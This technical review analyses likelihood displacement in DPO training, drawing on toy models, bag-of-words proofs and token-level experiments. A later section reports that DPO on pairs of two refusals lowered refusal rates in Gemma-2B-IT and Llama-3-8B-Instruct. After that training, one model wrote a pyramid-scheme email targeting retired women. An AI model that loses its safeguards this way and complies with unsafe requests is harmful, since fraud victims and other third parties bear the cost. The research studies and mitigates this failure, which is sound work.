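Ma and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that the gradients of different logits are nearly orthogonal, and so treating the logits as independent. Even without that assumption, a zero probability stays zero, because finite changes in the logits multiply softmax probabilities by finite factors. Ma and colleagues are therefore right that training from (0.5, 0.5, 0) cannot reach (0.1, 0, 0.9). Xu and colleagues are also right that the second policy minimizes the loss, and their theorem establishes only that. Kim and colleagues, who also study minimizers, show that zeros are preserved for responses that appear in the data, but let the policy take any values elsewhere.

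The objection is much weaker when the reference probability is small rather than zero, and a softmax with finite logits never gives exactly zero. In the model with the single parameter $w$, if the unseen response starts at one in a million and the other two start near 0.5, the unseen response reaches a probability of 0.87 by $w=-15$. With $\beta=0.1$, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap has by then weakened from 0.050 to 0.018, so training would still push in the same direction. A tiny starting probability therefore delays the shift but does not prevent it. The objection also doesn't apply to the rise from 0.11 to 0.23, which started well above zero.

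Ma and colleagues' second reason comes from a larger test, with 20 prompts and 20 responses, which they consider less extreme. The best response to prompt $x$ is again response $x$, but the quality of the other responses now falls with distance, as $e^{-0.6(y-x)^2}$ for response $y$. A response one step away has about 55% of the quality of the best response, and a response two steps away has 9%. They then withheld some prompt–response combinations, chosen at random, from training. Ordinary DPO reached a reward of 4.28 with nothing withheld, 3.98 with 20% withheld and 4.71 with 40% withheld. They saw no apparent problem with the withheld responses. In their view, the trouble in the eight-response test may come from its design, in which one response is right and all the others are equally wrong.

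These rewards show that withholding up to 40% of the combinations did no consistent damage, but they do not measure how much probability the withheld responses gained. How much a shift lowers quality also depends on where the mass goes, because a withheld response next to the best one has about half the best one's quality and one further away has almost none. Ma and colleagues also trained their reference model with 300 steps of DPO, so their starting point already includes any shift from those steps. A heat map of the final probabilities for the 20% case shows where the mass ended up, but not how far it moved.

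The two papers differ less on PPO. Ma and colleagues argue that PPO treats unseen responses better because of its penalty for leaving the reference model, not because of its loss on comparisons. This is close to Xu and colleagues' explanation. The test with 20 responses is best read as a case where displaced mass, if there was any, did little harm. It doesn't contradict the increase that Xu and colleagues saw.

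### A tree of paths and a single preference

In both grids each response is a single choice. Rafailov and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that contains the null-space proposition, built a small world in which responses consist of steps, as they do in a language model. Starting from a single point, the policy chooses one of three actions three times, so there are 27 possible paths. The first two actions lead to one of nine end points, and the third makes no difference to where the path ends. Calling the actions left, middle and right, the training went as follows:

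1. SFT on three paths: left at every step; middle, middle, left; and right at every step.
2. Preference training on one pair, with "middle, middle, left" as the chosen path and "left, left, left" as the rejected one.

The policy was a recurrent neural network, which uses the same weights at every step of every path, so it is closer to a language model than a table of 27 independent logits would be. If the policy had been such a table, with a third of the probability on each demonstrated path after SFT, preference training would only have raised the probability of the chosen path and lowered the probability of all the others.

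Rafailov and colleagues found that a "significant proportion" of the probability went to paths outside the preference data, while the paths in the pair could lose a great deal. The gains were concentrated on "a select few" paths. The researchers plotted each path's probability during training but did not report the total share that went to unseen paths. Independent logits would have multiplied the probabilities of all unseen paths by the same factor, so a few could grow by a larger factor than the rest only because of the network's shared weights.

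They repeated the experiment with two other losses, identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), and mass still left the pair under both. With $u$ again the growth in the gap between the two log-probabilities, IPO minimizes $(\beta u-1)^2$ and SLiC minimizes $\max(0,1-\beta u)$. Both losses reach their minimum when $u$ reaches $1/\beta$, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The trends were similar for $\beta$ of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.5, IPO and SLiC reach their minimum once the ratio of the two paths' probabilities has grown by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. So displacement does not require a gap that grows without limit. It is enough that the loss depends only on the gap and that the paths share weights.

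The DPO results varied a lot between runs. In one run with $\beta=0.1$, the chosen path kept a substantial share of the probability, and three repetitions again gave noisy curves. Rafailov and colleagues see this variation as a sign of how many solutions the loss allows. Because of it, we can't tell from a single run of this experiment which paths will gain in general.

The paper calls the paths in the preference pair in-distribution and all others out-of-distribution, so "right, right, right" counts as out-of-distribution even though the policy had just learned to imitate it. In a language model, the equivalent would be an answer from the SFT data that appears in no preference pair, and a shift of probability mass towards it might do no harm. The tree has no measure of quality for the other 25 paths, so the experiment cannot distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement.

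### The dispersion effect

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) call the movement of mass to unseen responses the dispersion effect. It is the last of three properties they attribute to DPO, after a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses and a gradual loss of influence over the chosen ones.

The small world has four prompts and ten responses. Responses 1 to 4 are the chosen ones, each the best answer to one of the prompts. Responses 5 to 8 are the rejected ones, and responses 9 and 10 are unseen, meaning they appear in no preference pair. A three-layer network first learned to give each of the first eight responses a probability of 0.12 and each unseen response 0.02. It then went through hundreds of passes of DPO. At first the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later the chosen responses began to lose probability too, and the unseen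 ones gained it.

With independent logits and plain gradient descent, the two unseen responses could never have risen above 0.02. Each comparison would raise one logit by exactly as much as it lowered another, so the changes would sum to zero over the eight compared responses. These eight start with equal probabilities, and the exponential function is convex, so the average of $e^{\Delta z}$ over them would be at least 1 and the softmax's denominator could not shrink. The unseen responses' gain must have come through the weights that the responses and prompts share.

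Yan and colleagues' own explanation starts elsewhere, with the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p^-}\bigg/\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p^+}=-\frac{p^+}{p^-}$$

If the chosen response has probability 0.5 and the rejected one 0.001, the derivative for the rejected response is 500 times as large. As $p^-$ goes to zero, that derivative grows without limit, while the derivative for the chosen response vanishes. From then on, they argue, DPO does little except lower the probability of the rejected response, and the probability of the chosen one is likely to fall too because the two share tokens and patterns. Ma and colleagues call the same ratio "gradient imbalance" and regard it as the root cause of DPO's limitations.

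But training does not adjust probabilities directly. The derivative with respect to a log-probability is the probability times the derivative above, which makes the two sides equal in size and opposite in sign. That is why the chosen and rejected logits moved by the same $d$ in the derivation at the start. Ma and colleagues' first theorem also has equal logit changes, and Yan and colleagues note in an appendix that the gradients are of the same scale for individual tokens. The imbalance therefore cannot by itself lower a chosen response's probability. The part of the explanation about shared tokens and patterns accounts for the drop.

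Yan and colleagues also say that the lost probability will "randomly disperse" into unseen responses. Their test has only two unseen responses, too few to show whether the probability spreads out or concentrates. In the tree experiment, which has many more unseen paths, it concentrated.

They then varied the starting probability, using 0.12 to represent responses the model itself would write (on-policy) and 0.02 to represent responses from elsewhere (off-policy). The dispersion was mildest when both chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12, and the best response then peaked at about 0.6. They caution that the toy model is designed to exaggerate these effects, since it trains on the same few pairs repeatedly, while real DPO training usually makes a single pass.

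In their language-model experiments, they trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters for one pass over mathematics problems, using four combinations of sources for the responses. The table compares the results for the smaller model. It gives log-probabilities averaged per token and the share of held-out problems from the MATH dataset for which GPT-4 gave full marks, which was 6.0% before DPO.

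| Source of chosen / rejected responses | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 / Baichuan2 | −0.918 to −0.968 | −0.939 to −0.998 | 7.9% |
| Dataset solutions / Baichuan2 | −1.678 to −1.627 | −0.924 to −1.229 | 4.8% |
| Baichuan2 / Qwen | −0.946 to −0.879 | −1.711 to −1.885 | 4.3% |
| Dataset solutions / Qwen | −1.747 to −1.662 | −1.711 to −1.827 | 3.2% |

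Yan and colleagues stress that the rejected responses lost probability most slowly in the first row, which also has the best score. But that is also the only row in which the chosen responses lost probability. In the other three rows they gained probability, and the model ended up worse than before DPO. The larger model shows the same pattern of rises and falls, and it too scored highest on these problems when it trained entirely on Baichuan2's responses. So the only training data that produced likelihood displacement in the language models also produced the best results, whereas in the toy model the chosen responses lost probability at the stage where training went wrong.

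## A bag-of-words model: mass goes to repeated distinguishing words

In the small networks, shared weights moved probability to unseen responses, but nobody could predict which ones would gain. Fisch and colleagues (2024), who also proved that the DPO loss lets nearly all the mass leave the training data, analysed a model simple enough to predict this. Their bag-of-words model draws every word of a response independently from one distribution, so a response's probability depends only on how often each word occurs in it.

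Let $c_w(y)$ be the number of times word $w$ occurs in response $y$, and let $\theta_w$ be the word's logit. A response of $n$ words has log-probability

$$\log\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_w c_w(y)\,\theta_w-n\log\sum_v e^{\theta_v}$$

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both have $n$ words. The last term is then the same for both and cancels from the DPO loss, so the loss depends on the logits only through $\theta\cdot\Delta$, where $\Delta=c(y^+)-c(y^-)$ is the difference in word counts. Every gradient step adds a positive multiple of $\Delta$ to the logits. If they all start at zero, after $t$ steps $\theta^{(t)}=\tau(t)\,\Delta$, where $\tau(t)$ is a positive number that grows with training. The logits rise for words more frequent in the chosen response, fall for words more frequent in the rejected one, and stay at zero for all other words.

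### The two propositions

Proposition 2 concerns an upper bound on the chosen response's probability. The bound replaces the logarithm of the sum by its largest term:

$$\log\tilde\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_w c_w(y)\,\theta_w-n\max_v\theta_v$$

For gradient descent on a single pair, with all logits starting at zero and both responses having positive probability under the reference model, the proposition says that at every step $t$

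$$\pi_{\theta^{(t)}}(y^+)\;\le\;\tilde\pi_{\theta^{(t)}}(y^+)\;\le\;\tilde\pi_{\theta^{(t-1)}}(y^+)$$

Fisch and colleagues add that the inequality is strict if the counts differ for more than one word. The second inequality is strict only if the chosen response also contains a word that does not have the largest $\Delta$. For example, when "cat cat cat" is chosen over "dog dog dog", the bound stays at 1.

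A response's probability can rise even though its upper bound never does. The bound starts at 1 for every response, so it must fall far before it constrains the probability.

Proposition 3 identifies where the mass goes. Let $\hat y$ be the response that repeats a word with the largest $\Delta$ $n$ times. The proposition is printed with probabilities, but its proof works with their logarithms:

$$\log\pi_{\theta^{(t)}}(y^+)-\log\pi_{\theta^{(t)}}(\hat y)=\tau(t)\,k,\qquad k=\sum_w c_w(y^+)\,\Delta_w-n\max_w\Delta_w\le 0$$

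The two propositions state the same fact, because the bound $\tilde\pi_\theta(y^+)$ equals $\pi_\theta(y^+)/\pi_\theta(\hat y)$. If $k$ is negative, the repeated word becomes more probable than the chosen response at the first step. Since $\pi_\theta(\hat y)$ cannot exceed 1, the chosen response's probability goes to zero as $\tau$ grows.

### "The cat sat" against "the dog sat"

A bag-of-words model with four equally likely words, "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", initially gives each of the 64 possible three-word responses a probability of 1.56%. People prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat", so $\Delta$ is $+1$ for "cat", $-1$ for "dog" and 0 for the other two words. Training raises the logit of "cat" by $\tau$ and lowers that of "dog" by the same amount.

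| $\tau$ | 0 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat sat" (chosen) | 1.56% | 2.2% | 1.56% | 0.86% |
| "the dog sat" (rejected) | 1.56% | 0.55% | 0.09% | 0.016% |
| "cat cat cat" | 1.56% | 8.8% | 28% | 47% |
| Upper bound on the chosen string | 100% | 25% | 5.6% | 1.8% |

At $\tau=2$, each draw is "cat" with probability 0.78, and "the" or "sat" with probability 0.105 each. The chosen string contains each word once, so its probability is $0.78\times0.105^2$, or 0.86%. Strings that contain "cat" at least twice have 87% of the total probability.

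The chosen string's probability rises at first, reaching 2.2% at $\tau=\ln 2$, although the bound drops from 100% to 25% over the same steps. A chosen response begins to lose probability when the average $\Delta$ of the words the model draws exceeds the average $\Delta$ of the words in the response. The words in "the cat sat" have an average $\Delta$ of one third, because only one of the three distinguishes it from the rejected string.

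Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but the peak comes early, when the chosen string is only four times as probable as the rejected one. "Cat cat cat" is already four times as probable as the chosen string at that point. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.626, so someone watching the loss would have good reason to continue training.

### Pairs that differ in few words

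The decline is worse when the two responses share most of their words. The comparison here uses six words that start out equally likely ("the", "a", "cat", "dog", "sat" and "ran"). The chosen response is still "the cat sat", which now starts at 0.46%. The table gives its probability after training on each of three rejected responses has brought the loss down to 0.263, with $\beta=0.1$.

| Rejected response | Highest probability of the chosen response | Probability at a loss of 0.263 | Limit |
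|---|---|---|---|
| "the dog sat" | 0.76% | 0.0006% | 0 |
| "the dog ran" | 1.4% | 0.53% | 0 |
| "a dog ran" | 3.7%, approached from below | 3.5% | 3.7% |

A shared word such as "the" contributes nothing to the gap, so a string gains more mass if "cat" replaces it. If the responses have no words in common, every word of the chosen response is a distinguishing word and $k$ is zero. The chosen response's probability then never falls, but the mass ends up split equally between it and 26 other strings made of "the", "cat" and "sat".

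Training on similar pairs also moves the logits further. The gap between the log-probabilities grows by $2\tau$ when one word is changed and by $6\tau$ when three are, so reaching the same loss takes $\tau=6$ in the first row and $\tau=2$ in the last. A real training run has one stopping point for all its pairs, and Fisch and colleagues conclude that early stopping must trade off damage on similar pairs against underfitting on more distinct ones.

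Results from language models complicate the advice to avoid similar pairs. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) trained three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on various sets of pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. Improvements on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat quality, tended to be larger when the edit distance between the chosen and rejected responses was smaller (correlation −0.51). But the pairs in its main datasets differed by about 340 to 540 token edits on average, far more than a difference of one word in three. *DCRM* also measured win rates, which can improve while the chosen responses lose probability.

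### What the model leaves out

A bag-of-words model ignores order, so "sat the cat" is as probable as "the cat sat". It also draws each word independently, so whatever the logits are, the most probable string of a given length repeats the highest-scoring word. The repetition therefore comes from the model's design, and DPO determines only which word is repeated.

The result would be very different if the model had separate logits for each position. Training on the pair would then raise the probability of "cat" in the second position only, and "the" and "sat" would keep their probabilities of 0.25 in the first and third. At $\tau=2$ the chosen string would have a probability of 4.8%, up from 1.56%, and it would keep rising towards 6.25%. A language model lies somewhere between this model and the bag-of-words model.

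The result also depends on the uniform starting point. A trained language model makes "cat cat cat" very improbable, which delays its gain but, as in the one-parameter model, does not prevent it. If "cat cat cat" starts a million times less probable than "the cat sat", and training multiplies a string's probability by $e^{\tau}$ for each "cat", before normalization, the two strings become equally probable at $\tau=6.9$. Fluent sentences with an extra "cat" would gain long before that. So for real systems, the model more plausibly predicts that distinguishing words will be overused where grammar permits, with outright repetition only in extreme cases.

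DPO can teach a language model to repeat itself less. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes pairs in which the chosen response was correct and the rejected one contained 2, 4, 8 or 16 repetitions, and reports a significant fall in repetition after training. No setting of the logits in a bag-of-words model could encode a preference against repetition.

### Do trained models overproduce what separates their pairs?

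The closest test used bold headings instead of words. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) added a request for bold sections to prompts from a public dataset and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with an exact number of bold sections. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the bold sections in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Bold sections per answer |
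|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |

Training on pairs that differed by one section raised the average number of sections from 5.9 to 81.1, although no response in those pairs had more than three. In the answer that Geng and colleagues print, the model put almost every word in its own bold markers. This closely resembles "cat cat cat", except that the text between the markers remains mostly readable. The two DPO controls show that the increase depends on the direction of the difference.

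The size of the effect is probably not typical. Geng and colleagues chose the learning rate and $\beta$ using validation data, and they used a variant of the loss that divides log-probabilities by response length. SFT also overshot, producing 24.6 sections after training on nine-section responses. Geng and colleagues did not report how the chosen responses' probabilities changed, but a model that averages 81 sections can rarely write a response with three.

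Going beyond the chosen response helps if the pairs differ in quality. In the same paper, DPO on UltraFeedback pairs written by weaker models raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, while SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered it to 54.0.

DPO on ordinary preference data also shifts a model's style toward features that are more common in the chosen responses. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-it write five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, then used reward models to pair the best with the worst. After DPO, the model used bold text and lists in a larger share of its answers, and the increase depended on which format the reward model favoured. In one of Huang and Goyal's datasets, Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote all the chosen responses and Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote all the rejected ones. The chosen responses had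 more emojis, and so did the trained models' outputs.

The evidence on individual words is weaker. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the instruction-tuned model used it 51.4 times. The instruction-tuned model had undergone instruction tuning and safety training as well as DPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of DPO.

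To test whether raters would reward such words, Juzek and Ward built 30 pairs of abstracts matched for length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. In 4,039 ratings, people picked the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a slight preference of the kind DPO might amplify. But when that abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, people picked it only 46.6% of the time.

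Whole phrases may spread in the same way. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that "rather than" was seven times as frequent in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Open reward models and the raters of preference data both favoured the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that training on preference pairs spreads it because each comparison covers only two responses, which rewards a single use without measuring how annoying the phrase becomes when repeated across many.

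At least one overused word came from SFT rather than DPO. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports what OLMo 3.1 32B answered at each stage of its training when asked roughly 200 times to pick a word. The base model never answered "serendipity", but the model did so 14% of the time after SFT, 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Comparing only the base and final models would have shown a small increase that could be wrongly attributed to DPO.

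Separating the stages requires measuring how often a feature occurs in chosen and rejected responses, and how often the model produces it before and after DPO. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production team that monitors both measurements for response length, formatting and emojis, to catch sudden increases before further training reinforces them.

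## Training on two similar answers: from No to Yes, and from refusal to compliance

A word that appears in neither response keeps its logit throughout training in the bag-of-words model, but in a trained language model it can gain more than the chosen word. This happened with "Yes" in some runs where Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer "No" to "Never". Each answer was one token long, so they could read the whole distribution over answers after each training step without sampling.

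### One prompt, one pair, one token

Razin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model has to accept or reject as something it would say. These prompts test for the view that the ends justify the means. The researchers began with one pass of SFT, using short answers as labels. Statements expressing the view, which a developer would want the model to reject, received a random label from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". The other statements received "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" or "Absolutely".

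They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers, using $\beta=0.1$. For each model and pair they made ten runs, each with a randomly chosen prompt, and kept only those in which the loss fell at every step. At least five runs remained for each model and pair. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over those runs, and the notable tokens whose probability rose. An underscore marks a leading space, since "Yes" and "_Yes" are different tokens.

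| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in chosen token | Gaining tokens, similar meaning | Gaining tokens, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | _Yes, _yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | _No | Yes, _Yes, _yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | _Yes, _yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, _No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, _yes, _Yes | – |
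| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, _Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

When one answer in the pair was "Yes" and the other was "No", the displaced probability mass went to other spellings of "Yes", which is harmless. Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only when the chosen and rejected answers were close in meaning.

Earlier papers blamed displacement on small models, on training with many examples or many tokens at once, or on the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, because the chosen token's probability also fell in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one pair of single-token answers, and in base models without SFT.

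The falls in the table run from the chosen token's highest probability to a later low, not from the start of training to the end. In four of the six rows, the chosen token was on average more probable after 100 steps than before training. "Yes" in OLMo-1B, for example, ended 0.18 above its starting probability. Comparing only the first and last steps would show no displacement in those four rows.

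### How long "Yes" stayed ahead

For three points in training, Razin and colleagues list the three tokens whose probability had increased most in each run. The table below shows these gains for OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Each gain is measured from the start of DPO and averaged over the runs in which the token was in the top three. The number of those runs, out of eight, is in brackets.

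| Token | After 5 steps | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.40 (8) | – | – |
| _yes | +0.30 (4) | – | – |
| _Yes | +0.18 (5) | – | – |
| No | +0.27 (4) | – | +0.02 (1) |
| _No | +0.04 (3) | +0.09 (8) | +0.44 (8) |
| _no | – | +0.90 (8) | +0.40 (8) |

After five steps, the listed gains, averaged over all eight runs, total about 0.66 for the three forms of "yes" and 0.15 for the forms of "no". The displacement is catastrophic at that point, because the model mostly agrees with a statement it was trained to reject. Twenty steps later, the chosen token itself has almost no probability, but the displacement has become benign because almost all the probability is on "_no" and "_No", which mean the same as the chosen answer.

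In four of the eight runs, "No" was among the tokens that gained the most probability after five steps, so the probability "Yes" gained in those runs must have come from other tokens. "Never" is one possible source, as are "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which SFT had taught the model to use for such statements.

The other models moved towards opposite answers less often. In Gemma-2B, "No" gained 0.82 on average in the first five steps, while "Yeah" made the top three in one of ten runs and "yes" in two. In Llama-3-8B trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" each appeared in one of five runs, with gains of 0.11 to 0.34.

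Without SFT, the OLMo-1B and Llama-3-8B base models no longer moved towards opposite answers, but Gemma-2B now did. "Yes" gained an average of 0.40 in probability in seven of its ten runs when "No" was the chosen token. Llama-3-8B instead showed a clear case of benign displacement. After 25 steps of preferring "Sure" to "Yes", "_certain" had gained 0.93 in all five runs, and 75 steps later the mass was back on "Sure".

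With the IPO loss and a learning rate ten times lower, probability shifted towards "Yes" later. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.50 in all ten runs by step 25. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "Yeah" rose by 0.45 in six runs. The largest fall in the probability of "No", the chosen token, averaged only 0.03, so hardly any of the mass that "Yeah" gained can have come from "No".

By step 100, the tokens with large gains in all of these experiments agreed with the chosen answer, so the shift from "No" to "Yes" was temporary. But ordinary DPO training seldom repeats one pair 100 times, so it could still stop while the wrong answer is ahead.

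### Why comparing "No" with "Never" can raise "Yes"

A token's unembedding is its vector of weights in the last layer. The logit of token $v$ is the inner product $\langle W_v,h\rangle$ of its unembedding $W_v$ and the hidden state $h$. If $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens, the gap between their log-probabilities is $\langle W_+-W_-,h\rangle$.

DPO widens this gap partly by moving $h$ in the direction $W_+-W_-$. Every token's logit depends on $h$, so the logits of tokens outside the pair change too. Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues gives the result for any such token $z$:

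$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x)=a(t)\Big[\langle W_z,\,W_+-W_-\rangle+c(t)\Big]$$

Because $a(t)$ is positive and $c(t)$ is the same for every $z$, the token outside the pair that gains the most in log-probability is the one whose unembedding has the largest inner product with $W_+-W_-$. This difference plays the same role as the difference in word counts in the bag-of-words model, except that here a token outside the pair can score higher than the chosen one.

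An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how. Let "No" be $(-1,1)$, "Never" $(-2,0)$ and "Yes" $(1,1)$. Then

$$W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}=(-1,1)-(-2,0)=(1,1)$$

and the inner products with this difference are 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 2 for "Yes". We can think of the first coordinate as how affirmative a word is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so a move away from "Never" is a move towards the affirmative side, where "Yes" is.

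Suppose the three words start with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unembeddings stay fixed and training adds $s\,(1,1)$ to the hidden state:

| $s$ | 0 | 0.27 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The probability of "No" rises a little while "Never" still has probability to lose, then falls as "Yes" becomes the most likely answer. The DPO loss decreases throughout because the ratio of the probability of "No" to that of "Never" keeps growing. "Yes" was the least likely of the three words at the start, so the example also does not fit the competing prediction that the most likely word gains probability.

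In the experiments, DPO changed the unembeddings as well as the hidden state. Each step adds a multiple of $h$ to $W_+$ and subtracts the same multiple from $W_-$, which helps the chosen token. If $s_v=\langle W_v,W_+-W_-\rangle$ is the score of token $v$, the formal version of Theorem 1 rearranges to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^+\mid x)=a(t)\Big[s_+-\sum_v\pi(v\mid x)\,s_v+(1-p^++p^-)\,\|h\|^2\Big]$$

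with $p^+$ and $p^-$ the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. The last term is the gain from the model with independent logits, multiplied by $\|h\|^2$, and it is never negative. If the hidden state could not change, only this term would remain and the chosen token could not fall. The other two terms come from the movement of $h$. They are negative when the chosen token scores below the average token, weighted by probability.

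The chosen token's score, $s_+=\|W_+\|^2-\langle W_+,W_-\rangle$, can be low because its unembedding is similar to the rejected token's. The weighted average rises if likely tokens outside the pair have unembeddings that point along $W_+-W_-$. According to Theorem 1, these two quantities drive the fall.

Whether "Yes" or "No" gains log-probability faster depends on the lengths of the hidden state and the unembeddings. In the example, the hidden state that produces the starting probabilities has $\|h\|^2=3.3$. If training also changed the unembeddings, "No" would at first gain about twice as fast as "Yes". Making the unembeddings three times as long and the hidden state a third as long leaves every starting probability unchanged, but "Yes" would then gain more than five times as fast as "No".

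Razin and colleagues checked one part of this account in the trained models. They split $W_+-W_-$ into a part parallel to the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six combinations of model and pair, so unrelated or opposite tokens can gain probability. But a long perpendicular part does not predict that they will. It was most dominant in Gemma-2B trained on "No" and "Never", where its length was 3.14, against 0.16 for the parallel part. In that case "No" gained probability in every run, while "yes" or "Yeah" did so only rarely.

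The theorems have other limits. They treat the hidden state for each prompt as a free parameter, and they describe the direction of change at only one moment. Because $W_+-W_-$ changes during training, the ranking of tokens can change too, as it did in OLMo-1B between steps 5 and 25. The theorems also rank tokens by their gain in log-probability, so a token that starts with a probability of one in a billion can rank first and still receive almost no probability mass.

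For answers of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a similar formula that adds inner products between the hidden states of a third response and those of the chosen and rejected ones. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. These terms generally raise the probability of responses that share an opening with the chosen one and lower the probability of those that share an opening with the rejected one. For most other responses, the signs of the coefficients are hard to assess, so the formula doesn't let us predict in general what kind of response will gain probability.

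*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) extended the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled responses to a prompt against one another. In GRPO too, a correct response gains less probability, or loses more, the more closely its hidden states align with those of incorrect responses.

### Two refusals in one pair

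When answers are longer, nobody can list every possible response, but researchers can sometimes sort responses into two kinds and measure the total probability of each. Razin and colleagues did this for refusals. They used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse dangerous requests more often. Both models already refused most of these requests.

The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe prompts. After removing a few, 435 remained, and 85% of them served for training. The procedure was the standard one for DPO with a model's own responses:

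1. The model wrote two responses to each request.
2. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal beat a non-refusal.
3. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model called PairRM picked the better one. Picking at random gave similar results.
4. The model trained on these pairs for one pass, which at 32 pairs per update is about 12 updates.

Because the models were already cautious, both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme, even though both responses in the pair for that request were refusals. The chosen response declined to write the email, the rejected one declined to help with a pyramid scheme, and both ended with the same offer of other help.

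| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Refusal rate after DPO | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| Average change in chosen log-probability | −59.2 | −48.1 |

These refusal rates are for the training requests, and the rates for held-out requests fell by similar amounts. Refusal rates are much better evidence that probability mass moved than the log-probabilities of single long responses, because a refusal rate estimates the total probability of all refusals. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 41 percentage points moved from refusals to answers that comply.

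### Worse than the rejected response

In the refusal experiment, the responses that gained probability were much worse than both the chosen and rejected responses. In most pairs, the rejected response was a good refusal that PairRM scored lower than the chosen one, so a model trained to give only the rejected responses to those requests would still have refused them all. Similarly, "Yes" is a far worse answer than either "No" or "Never" to a statement the model should reject.

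This can happen because the loss for such a pair only ranks one refusal above another. Every compliant answer to that request is an unseen response, so the loss never compares refusing with complying. The fact that both responses refuse largely cancels out of the comparison. Training then acts on their differences, such as wording, and that pair's loss does not penalize a move towards compliance.

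Few of the other pairs could offset this. If about 74.4% of the responses in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pairs were refusals, matching its measured refusal rate, and more than 70% of the pairs held two refusals, then fewer than about 9% of pairs contained one refusal and one compliant answer. The estimate is rough because the model sampled the pairs at a higher temperature than was used to measure the refusal rate. The remaining pairs held two compliant answers, so even the chosen response was bad.

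Several papers had already found that DPO can lower scores on mathematics problems, where only a few responses are correct and almost any displacement of probability mass does harm. With unsafe requests, by contrast, much of the displaced mass went to responses that were not refusals, even though there were many acceptable refusals it could easily have gone to.

Razin and colleagues also trained each model on only the pairs with two refusals, and separately on only the pairs with two compliant answers. The refusal rate dropped in both cases. If displaced mass always went to the opposite kind of answer, lowering the probability of two compliant answers should have raised the refusal rate. Part of the drop may therefore come from a more general weakening of refusals, which other researchers had also found after SFT on apparently harmless data.

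Razin and colleagues also trained on SORRY-Bench's human-labelled pairs, each with one refusal and one compliant answer. The chosen responses gained probability, and refusal rates did not fall. This supports the explanation that similar pairs cause the displacement, but the control is imperfect because the learning rate was a fifth of that in the main experiment and the responses came from other models.

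Training on only the 5% of original pairs whose responses had the least similar hidden states (about 18 pairs) raised refusal rates. The log-probability of the chosen responses still fell by 45.7 for Gemma-2B-IT and 27.7 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding an SFT term to the loss on the full set also prevented the drop in refusals and made the chosen responses more probable, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

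### Later tests of the pattern

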